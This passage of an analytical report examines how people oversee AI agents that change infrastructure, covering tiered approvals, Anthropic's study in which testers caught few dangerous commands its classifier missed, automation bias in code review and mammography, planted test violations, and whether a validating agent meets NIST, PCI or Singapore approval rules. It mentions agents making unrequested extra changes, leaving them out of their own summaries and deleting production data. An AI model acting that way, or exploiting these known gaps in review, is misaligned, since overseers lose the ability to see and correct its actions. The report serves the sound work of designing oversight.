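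|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | Restart a service that stores no data | Audits a sample |
| Notify | Medium risk | Change when an alarm goes off | Receives a notice and can step in |
| Approve | High risk or irreversible | Open a firewall port | Decides before it takes effect |

In the top tier of AWS's design, an automated check removes clear policy violations before they reach a reviewer. If nobody answers a review request in time, it goes to a second reviewer or the system applies a safe default, usually blocking the action.

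Suppose 490 of the 9,811 passed proposals belong to the approval tier and contain 4 of the 10 missed violations. If the engineer reads all 490 before they take effect, she stops 2 of the 4 violations, and those 2 are likely to be among the most harmful. A random 5 per cent audit after execution takes about as much reading but prevents no violations.

This advantage disappears if the company assigns changes to the wrong tiers. A missing inventory entry could make a change look harmless to the validator and also put it in the autonomous tier, so the engineer would never see it. AWS's guidance is inconsistent about which changes need human approval. These tiers let low-risk, reversible actions proceed without approval, while the AWS baseline described earlier requires one person to approve even low-risk changes. A company with thousands of such changes a day would need many more reviewers under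 the baseline.

#### Supervision of results

The case for dropping individual approvals is clearest when delay does harm. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a regional technology chief at Extreme Networks describes an agent that finds a misconfigured network policy at 2 a.m. The agent confirms that its repair is within set limits and applies it. In the morning, a person reads a summary with links to the logs and the cause of the fault. If the agent had waited for approval, the network might have stayed down all night. The reviewer can also check whether the repair worked, which nobody could have known at 2 a.m.

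Extreme Networks sells networking equipment and software, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting automated repairs. But the article sets strict conditions for each agent, which needs limited permissions, temporary access and a complete record of what it did and why, and should at first only suggest changes. In a second example, an agent with looser limits repairs a similar fault at 4 a.m. but also makes three other changes, which the person who reads the logs in the morning does not notice.

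The summary therefore needs to come from the executor's records, or someone at least has to check it against them, because an agent's own account may leave out the changes that matter. Supervising results, like relying on logs and alarms, also happens too late to prevent lasting damage, such as a leak of customer data through a port that an agent opened.

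## Do people still catch what the validator missed?

Only one large study allows a count of how many of a validator's misses people catch. In 2026 Anthropic compared auto mode's classifier with paid testers, who stopped only about 5 per cent of the dangerous commands that the classifier let through. The testers didn't see the classifier's verdict. Experiments in code review and radiology have examined what changes when people see a machine's opinion first, and the radiology results suggest that a wrong "all clear" makes people more likely to overlook a fault.

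### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers let through, and the testers stopped 6 that the classifier let through. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

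| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5.2 per cent), compared with 14.6 per cent of those it blocked. If people and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, and a shortfall this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. People and the classifier therefore often seem to miss the same commands, perhaps because those that got past the classifier looked more ordinary.

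The classifier alone would have let through 11.0 per cent of these commands. Adding a tester to review everything it passed would have lowered that to 10.4 per cent. The correlation (φ) between the classifier's misses and the testers' misses is only 0.09, but it could not have exceeded 0.14 because the testers missed so many commands of every kind.

The testers stopped only six of the 116, or 5.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 11 per cent. They may have stopped some of the six without noticing the danger. Claude Code's ordinary users reject about 3 per cent of prompts, and if the testers did the same for unrelated reasons, they would have stopped three or four of the 116 by accident.

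The result may not apply to an engineer reviewing firewall rules. The testers were working on unfamiliar code with nothing of their own at stake, and approving prompts interrupted their task. An engineer whose job is to review changes, and who would be held responsible for a leak, would probably be more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it has not described the commands in any detail, so outsiders can't check whether all 116 misses were dangerous.

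Anthropic said it aimed to compare auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. Its earlier account of auto mode called the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The tester study does not contradict that, because it had no group of careful reviewers.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped only about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although testers who approved prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 of them.

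### Approval rates

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, up from the 93 per cent it reported earlier. A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of prompts if only one in a hundred deserved rejection. The tester study is better evidence because every planted command should have been stopped.

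Other figures do suggest that many users find the prompts a nuisance. Sixty-two per cent of users have at some point switched to a mode without permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Users also reject 39 per cent of plans, but that figure is harder to interpret because they see a plan before the work starts, when they can still easily change its direction. Nobody has reported planting dangerous steps in plans to see whether people catch them.

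### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

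Those percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 63 with serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate would be 6.3 per cent. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, the rate would be 2.4 per cent. The extra flags might come from actions that auto mode blocked. The two modes would be equally safe, even though the published percentages differ widely.

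Users also choose their mode, and people who approve actions manually may do riskier work. Some harmful actions in manual sessions may have run under a standing approval, without anyone seeing a prompt. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but it cannot show that auto mode caused the difference.

### Code reviewers who start from a machine's review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs containing planted faults. Before writing each review, the developers received either no help, a review by ChatGPT, or a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but presented it as automated.

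| | No automated review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The developers kept 89 per cent of the issues ChatGPT raised and mostly commented on the lines it had pointed to. They added very little to its reviews, which already contained 42 per cent of the planted faults on average. If they kept all of those, they found roughly one in seven of the faults ChatGPT missed, whereas developers working alone found half of all the faults. The one-in-seven figure is rough because it combines an average with a median. The faults ChatGPT missed may also have been harder to find. One missed fault made a program convert numbers to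 hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

The automated reviews did not save time either, since developers had to read and check the comments. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect some effects.

Developers who got ChatGPT's reviews read lists of complaints, whereas an engineer in pre-screening sees only changes that the validator has passed. A pass may make her think that no part of a change needs a close look, instead of drawing her attention to particular lines. One of ChatGPT's reviews reported no problems, the closest the experiment came to a pass, but too few developers read it to measure its effect.

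An earlier OpenAI study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), reports more favourable results for people working with a machine's comments. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family to criticise code, then paid contractors to review code either alone or starting from the model's comments. With the comments, contractors wrote much more comprehensive reviews than they did alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did.

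The contractors improved the reviews mainly by deleting bad comments and less often by adding new ones, so the combined reviews were no more comprehensive than the model's alone. Deleting bad comments would help in escalation-only review, where a person separates real violations from false alarms. The result is less encouraging for pre-screening, where the reviewer has to find what the validator did not mention. Today's models are much stronger, so the exact rates from both studies are out of date, but how people respond to a machine's comments may have changed less.

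### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

Radiologists have used a similar automated check for more than twenty years. *Computer-aided detection* marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. When the software fails to mark a cancer, the radiologist is in much the same position as an engineer reviewing a change that violates policy but has passed the validator.

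In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied this situation directly. They chose 60 cases, half of them cancers, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others saw them without.

| Software's output for the cancer | Recalled without marks | Recalled with marks |
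|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Not marked at all | 46% | 21% |

Readers recalled less than half as many of the unmarked cancers when they could see that the software had marked nothing. Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on the images. Without those six, the share of unmarked cancers recalled still fell from 54 to 33 per cent.

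Alberdi and colleagues added the second group as a control only after the first produced surprisingly poor results, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The first group also knew the software from an earlier trial in which the software missed far fewer cancers. Nobody told them that this set was different, and some did not notice. A validator's performance could also worsen without reviewers being told, for example after a change of model.

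In a newer study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median share of those cancers that readers caught fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the tool. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to describe the same study and gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

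In this study, at least, the AI misled readers less when it wrongly marked a healthy case than when it left a cancer unmarked. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of the wrongly marked cases, compared with 21 per cent when they worked unaided.

Larger effects appeared when the machine recommended a specific answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to standard categories with help from what they believed was an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82 per cent of images when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how a deployed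 tool performs. A reviewer who sees "complies with policy" also receives a specific answer, although she only has to accept or reject it.

#### The MASAI trial

Despite these effects, people using AI can do better overall. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual process, in which two radiologists read every examination. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist in the AI group read examinations that the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas.

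*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the control group, with the same false-alarm rate in both. Cancers found between screening rounds, many of which screening had presumably missed, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse on that measure, and it did. Radiologists' reading workload was 44 per cent lower with AI support, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

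The trial suggests that any harm from trusting the software's misses was smaller than the benefit of its correct warnings. It doesn't show how often radiologists caught cancers that the software had scored as low-risk, which would be the equivalent of an engineer catching a validator's misses. The trial also differs from pre-screening because at least one radiologist read every examination, whether or not the software marked it as suspicious. Under pre-screening, the engineer sees only the changes that passed, so she gets false reassurance from the validator's misses but doesn't see its correct warnings.

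Adding a validator can make the process safer even if the engineer then catches almost nothing. If the validator misses 10 per cent of violations and the engineer catches only 5 per cent of those, 9.5 per cent of violations take effect, compared with 50 per cent if she worked alone and caught half. But the company is then relying almost entirely on the validator and paying an engineer to read thousands of proposals for very little extra protection.

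### Anchoring and rare targets

People who see a verdict first tend to *anchor* on it: they start from the machine's answer and move away from it too little. For example, they can look less carefully where the machine has flagged nothing. In a study described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Their accuracy improved, presumably because the AI usually flagged the right areas.

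People can also notice a fault and then decide not to act on it. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that some readers noticed an abnormality but took the absence of marks as a reason not to recall the woman. The eye-tracking results AuntMinnie reports are consistent with this. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes rested on the image 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, for an average of 0.54 and 0.56 seconds each time. These changes are small compared with the fall in catches from 71 to 39 per cent, so less searching may not fully explain it.

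People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a machine's opinion. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that cancer is present in about 0.4 per cent of North American screening examinations. If AI removed the least suspicious half, that would rise only to 0.8 per cent. A validator has the opposite effect because it filters out bad proposals before people review the rest. In the earlier example with 10,000 proposals, it lowers the rate of bad ones from one in 100 to one in 981.

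The two mechanisms probably reinforce each other. Suppose the engineer has doubts about half of the violations and 5 per cent of the acceptable proposals. Without a validator, she would have doubts about 50 violations and 495 acceptable proposals, so about one doubt in eleven would be justified. Among the proposals that the validator passes, she would have doubts about 5 violations and 490 acceptable proposals, so only one in 99 would be justified. If each doubt takes an hour to investigate and leads to a complaint from a colleague, she will soon learn to ignore her doubts. Automation bias can therefore be a sensible response to experience with a reliable validator, and not only a result of laziness.

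This also makes it hard to apply laboratory results to practice. Cancers made up half of Alberdi's cases and two-thirds of those in the study that AuntMinnie describes. Reviewers who almost never see a violation may do worse than those readers did. But people may take more care when a mistake would do real harm than when they know they are looking at test cases.

### Remedies

#### Judging before seeing the verdict

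Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers the automated review only after they have inspected the code themselves. Laboratory experiments on searching for rare cancers give this some support. People who had to search an image before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers than people who saw the marks immediately, and raised no more false alarms.

The software has to enforce the order, because an instruction may not be enough. Alberdi's readers were told to examine the films normally before looking at the computer's output, but they still recalled far fewer of the unmarked cancers than the other group did. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a stricter arrangement in a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the examination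 went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The study found that this worked better than conventional reading.

A company that already uses pre-screening can copy that design with little extra work. In the example, the validator passes 9,811 of the 10,000 proposals, so having the engineer read all 10,000 without seeing any verdicts would add only about 2 per cent to her work. A change would take effect only if both she and the validator passed it. One in 100 of the proposals she read would then be a violation, the same rate as with no validator.

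Hiding the validator's verdict from reviewers would probably help only to a limited extent, though. Anthropic's testers also judged without seeing a verdict, and they caught about 5 per cent of the classifier's misses. Hiding the verdict removes anchoring, but it can't help a reviewer recognise a violation that is hard for both the reviewer and the validator to detect.

#### Planted violations and warnings

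If the engineer sees only passed proposals, the company can make violations more common by planting some. Adding 89 to the 9,811 passed proposals would bring the rate back to 1 per cent, and she would see a violation about every two working days. The executor would have to refuse the planted ones even if she approved them.

The planted cases would also measure how well she reviews. If she caught half of the 89, her true rate would probably lie between 40 and 60 per cent. But the planted cases should resemble the validator's real misses, for example violations that it passed in earlier tests. If they are all missing expiry dates, she will get better at finding those but may not get better at finding other violations. She may also start to treat every suspicious proposal as a drill. Anthropic planted commands to measure attention, not to improve it, and there seems to be no published test of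 whether planted violations help people review agents' changes better.

Warnings take less effort, but sources differ on whether they help. A legal commentary published by Mondaq dismisses memos that tell people to "review carefully" as theatre. It recommends random checks outside the normal queue, audits that look for right answers reached for the wrong reasons, and clear authority to stop an agent, but gives no data on how well these work. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports three experiments on warning people that the computer can be wrong. The warning had no effect in the first experiment. A stronger one reduced over-reliance in the second, and the third, where cancers were rarer, had a similar result.

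A specific warning seems more promising than a general reminder. If tests show that the validator misses half of the changes that open access to machines with customer data, the review screen could display that figure beside each such proposal. The experiments don't show whether the warning would still work after an engineer had seen it many times.

#### Shorter queues

The fall in the catch rate from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's study is an argument for short review sessions. A company could limit how many proposals an engineer reads in one sitting, or give her only the high-risk ones. At best, this would keep her at the level of a fresh reviewer, and the fresh testers still missed 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. MASAI does not show whether shorter sessions help, because it reduced workload by dropping the second reader for most examinations, not by shortening anyone's session.

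Escalation-only review produces the shortest queue, and in the earlier example nearly half of the proposals in that queue are violations. This should reduce both reviewer fatigue and the tendency to overlook rare violations. But the violations the validator misses never enter the queue, so even an attentive engineer can't catch them.

#### Reviewing plans

A company could also ask people to approve plans instead of individual actions, so that one decision can cover an hour of an agent's work. In the firewall example, the engineer might approve a plan to open one port on web-07 to the partner's monitoring address until the end of the year. Reviewing the plan gives her a good chance to notice that the partner's contract has ended.

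A reviewer who approves a plan would not see a mistyped address or a missing expiry date in the rule the agent later writes. The validator would have to compare each change with both the approved plan and the policy, and escalate anything not in the plan. A fixed program can easily check that an address matches. To test whether people review plans more carefully than permission prompts, researchers could put the same violation in a plan for one group and in a prompt for another, then compare how many people in each group stop it.

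## Can a validating agent count as the required second approver?

A validating agent can satisfy a rule that requires an independent check, but not one that requires a second person. Whether it counts as the second approver therefore depends on the rule's exact wording, which varies even within a single standard.

Two rulebooks show the range of requirements. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is the US government's catalogue of safeguards for computer systems. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2025) applies to companies that handle payment card data.

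| Rule | Operative words | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, separation of duties (AC-5) | "different individuals or roles" | Separate people or separate roles |
| NIST, change control (CM-3) | "approve or disapprove such changes" | A decision, with no approver specified |
| NIST, dual authorisation (CM-5(4)) | "two qualified individuals" | Two people |
| NIST, independent filters (AC-4(27)) | "redundant and independent filtering mechanisms" | An independent check by software |
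| Card standard, code review (6.2.3) | "manual or automated processes" | A review by people, software or both |
| Card standard, manual code review (6.2.3.1) | "individuals other than the originating code author" | A different person, then management approval |

### NIST's controls on duties and changes

The clearest case is NIST's dual authorisation control, which requires two qualified individuals to approve and implement any change to the parts of a system that an organisation chooses to protect this way. Both need enough expertise to judge whether the change is correct, and both are accountable for it. NIST also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. "Individuals" almost certainly means people, because elsewhere in the catalogue NIST writes "processes acting on behalf of users" when it means to include software. A firewall rule approved by one engineer and one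 validating agent would therefore still need a second person's approval.

Separation of duties is more open to counting an agent, which could arguably hold one of the "roles". But this control is meant to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", and an engineer who controls both the proposer and the validator doesn't need an accomplice. Two agents therefore serve that purpose only if different people control them. NIST adds that staff who administer access controls should not also administer audits, so an engineer who sets the agents' permissions should not also run the log.

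A parallel US rule, reproduced in Truyo's *AC.L2-3.1.4*, also allows dividing functions among "different individuals or roles". But for support work such as configuration management and testing, it refers only to different individuals, so it is harder to argue that an agent could be one of the parties.

The change-control rule is the most permissive. The organisation decides which types of change to control, documents them, approves or rejects each proposed change and keeps records. NIST mentions review boards as one way to do this but does not require a person to make every decision. A company could reasonably let its validator approve restarts of minor services if it had documented that choice.

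For some systems, an additional control requires software to block changes until the organisation has received the "designated approvals". CSF Tools' *CM-3* lists it in NIST's High baseline, the controls for systems where a failure would do the most damage. In the firewall pipeline, the executor blocks each change until someone else has approved it.

Some industries expect a second person even where the general text is looser. Aerospace Corporation's spacecraft guidance, *CM-3(4)*, gives an example in which one engineer proposes a software patch and another official signs off on its security impact before upload. A validator's report could help that official decide, but would not replace the signature.

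NIST does accept software as an independent check in one setting, the filters that inspect data passing between networks with different security rules. Two filters count as independent only if they run as separate processes and use different code and supporting libraries, as with image filters from different vendors. By that standard, one model running in two sessions would not qualify, even with different instructions. Two models from different companies might, although they can still make many of the same mistakes. NIST's definition covers only how the filters are built, so a company would have to measure separately how often they fail together.

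### Code review under the card standard

The card standard requires companies to review all their custom software. WithPCI, a reference site that reproduces the standard's text, includes a note that the review may be manual, automated or both. Only manual reviews fall under the stricter rule in WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, which requires that the reviewers be people other than the code's author, that they know secure coding, and that management approve the change before release.

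Oddly, a company that relies entirely on a validator can claim to have done an automated review, while a company that has people read the code needs both a second person and a manager. The automated review must still look for existing and emerging vulnerabilities, and the company must correct them before release. Tests with planted vulnerabilities would be good evidence that the validator can find them. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4* also requires separate roles so that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed", which suggests that a review without an approval is not enough.

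According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, "management" can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer, so it need not be a senior executive. A manual review therefore normally involves three people.

When an agent writes the code, it is less clear whether the author is the agent or the engineer who directed it. If the agent is the author, the engineer may review the result. Treating the engineer as the author, and so barring her from reviewing it, seems safer, because otherwise developers could avoid independent review of their work by having an agent write it.

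The standard's login rules require two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical token, so that an attacker has to defeat both. The PCI Security Standards Council says two passwords don't count because that is "using one factor twice". Two agents that run on the same model and read the same policy are a little like two passwords, since the same misleading document or misreading may defeat both.

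### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore has published official guidance specifically for AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it in January, and *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is the May update from IMDA, the country's media and communications authority. Its recommendations to organisations are not binding.

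Under IMDA's guidance, a validating agent can support the human approver at a significant checkpoint but not replace them. IMDA recommends human approval at these checkpoints, which include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions, and unusual agent behaviour. It also recommends automated monitoring to complement human oversight, and lists agents that monitor other agents as one option. For less consequential actions, IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale and describes arrangements in which people only audit actions afterwards.

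The May version of Singapore's framework presents monitoring agents as one of several ways to monitor. It does not support the claim in the legal commentary on Mondaq that the framework treats them as a "baseline expectation".

Two of IMDA's case studies show how companies separate an agent's work from a person's approval. Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents to help prepare memos on the source of a customer's wealth. The agents extract information, write drafts and check them, but they have no authority to decide, so a person gives the final approval.

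Dayos, which sells business automation, sorts its own IT requests into three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The user confirms the agent's proposal |
| 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts | A qualified engineer |
| 10% | Security changes, production releases | People do the work without the agent |

A chart of accounts lists the categories in which a company records its money, so a wrong change could distort its financial records. Dayos lets the agent propose such a change but requires an engineer to approve it. The firewall rule would fall into the last tier, where the agent may not act at all.

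The first tier is weak as a separation of duties because the user who confirms an access request may be the person who wants the access. Dayos audits a sample of first-tier actions biweekly and reserves "permission modifications" for people, so perhaps only minor access is granted this way. The case study does not specify which requests would count as minor.

IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything automatically. That rate can mislead when a validating agent screens proposals first. In the earlier example, even a perfect reviewer would reject only about 0.1 per cent of the proposals that passed screening. Checking whether reviewers catch deliberately planted violations would be a better test.

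Official and commercial guidance differ on what should happen when no reviewer responds. IMDA suggests blocking an action if the human supervisors are unreachable. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* covers changes to agents themselves and allows automatic approval of low-risk changes after a timeout. Automatic approval may be sensible for a small wording change in an agent's instructions, but it could not count as the second approval under NIST's dual authorisation, because nobody would have looked at the change.

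### One engineer behind both agents

Suppose the company in the firewall example runs both agents itself. One engineer writes the proposer's instructions, sets up the validator and its policy, and approves the changes that pass. The log for each change still lists a proposer, a validator, an approver and an executor, which looks like a thorough separation of duties.

| Separation | On paper | In fact |
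|---|---|---|
| Drafting and checking | Two agents with separate accounts | The same engineer instructs both |
| Checking and approving | The validator gives a verdict before she signs | She can change the policy until the proposal passes |
| Approving and executing | Only the executor can change the firewall | Real, if she cannot alter the executor or its keys |
| Operating and auditing | The log records every step | Real, if somebody else controls the log |

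If she wanted to open a port for a dishonest purpose, she could loosen the policy, have the proposer draft the rule, and approve it herself. The signature would be valid, so the executor would apply the rule. Because she could do this without an accomplice, the arrangement doesn't achieve the purpose of NIST's separation of duties, even though it has four parties.

An honest mistake could get through just as easily. If she believes that server logs do not count as customer data, she may write it into both agents' instructions, and then neither the validator nor her own review would catch the misreading. The validator could still catch slips such as a missing expiry date.

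IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity and tying it to a supervising agent, a person or a department. An auditor who followed those links here would find the same engineer behind the proposer, the validator and the approval, which a log of only the agents' names would not show.

The simplest fix is to give a colleague control of the validator's policy and settings, so that the engineer could not loosen the policy alone. AWS similarly recommends treating changes to an agent's guardrails as high-risk and requiring approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. Giving a colleague this control would help with separation of duties, but it would not meet the requirement for dual authorisation because the colleague would not see each firewall rule.

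To meet that requirement, the colleague would have to join her in approving and implementing each protected change. The company could limit the extra work by requiring both people only for its riskiest changes. In the earlier example, 490 of the passed proposals were high-risk, so the colleague would need about ten working days to read them at 50 a day.

A very small company may not have a suitable colleague to act as second approver. Where staff have to fill several roles, the card standard lets a company use additional procedural controls to meet the goal of the standard's role-separation rule. It also allows outside specialists to do manual code reviews. Hiring one for the occasional high-risk change would add a second person's separate judgement, which a third agent configured by the same engineer would not provide.

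### Who answers for a violation that passes?

Suppose the validator passes a firewall rule that exposes customer data, the engineer approves it, and the data leaks. The engineer, the policy's author and the company that operates the agents could each be held responsible. The guidance partly supports holding each of them responsible.

The argument for holding the engineer responsible is that she had the authority to stop the change and approved it. NIST's dual authorisation makes the approvers accountable, and IMDA considers the people who oversee agents accountable for what the agents do. Personal responsibility also gives her a reason to read carefully, which matters because the validator faces no consequences for a mistake.

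According to an article on Mondaq, people who approve without enough time, context or expertise are not really overseeing anything. A reviewer's employer largely determines how much time she has. With 50 proposals in an eight-hour day, she has nearly ten minutes for each, but with 500 she has less than one. It would be hard to justify blaming her for missing a subtle violation in that minute, and whoever set her workload should share the responsibility.

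Even so, an impossible workload may not fully protect her. Mondaq warns that after an agent causes harm, people may ask whether a lawyer, doctor or other regulated professional kept the independent judgement her role required. Someone who routinely deferred to the agent could struggle to show this. An engineer in a similar position would do well to report in writing that she cannot review the proposals properly, and to refuse any she does not understand.

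When the validator correctly applies a faulty policy, the policy's author is the more natural person to hold accountable. But an author can't foresee every use of a rule, and somebody else may have chosen to let the validator apply it without human review. In IMDA's case study of PwC Singapore, these duties are divided for an agent system that drafts reports. A technical team maintains the guardrails and handles model changes, the users check the drafts, and a "use case owner" remains accountable for appropriate human oversight. That system produces text for people to edit, so the users' check is a stronger safeguard there than it could be in a pipeline that applies most changes unread.

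The operator's responsibility is the hardest to avoid. IMDA holds organisations accountable for the agents they deploy, and advises them to set out obligations in contracts when an outside supplier is involved. Under escalation-only review, no person approves the changes that the validator passes, so there is no human approver to hold responsible. The company chose that arrangement and saved the cost of the reviews, so there is a strong reason to hold it responsible to the customers whose data leaked. These control catalogues and guidelines do not settle whether it must compensate them, which depends on the applicable law and contracts.

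Holding the company responsible does not identify who should fix the problem. Mondaq describes how responsibility can dissolve when an agent's behaviour slowly changes. The developers made reasonable choices, the monitoring team was looking for other faults, and the written policies did not anticipate the failure. A company can reduce this risk by deciding in advance who answers for each kind of failure. One reasonable division would be:

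| What the log shows | Who answers within the company |
|---|---|
| The policy allowed the opening | The policy's owner |
| The inventory omitted the customer data | The inventory's owner |
| The validator misapplied the policy and nobody reviewed the change | Whoever allowed it to approve such changes alone |
| The engineer had the facts and enough time, and approved the change | The engineer |

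This division works only if the log records the policy version, the facts the validator received and what the engineer saw on screen. Without these records, the company could not tell whether the policy or the validator's verdict was wrong, and the engineer's signature might be the only evidence.
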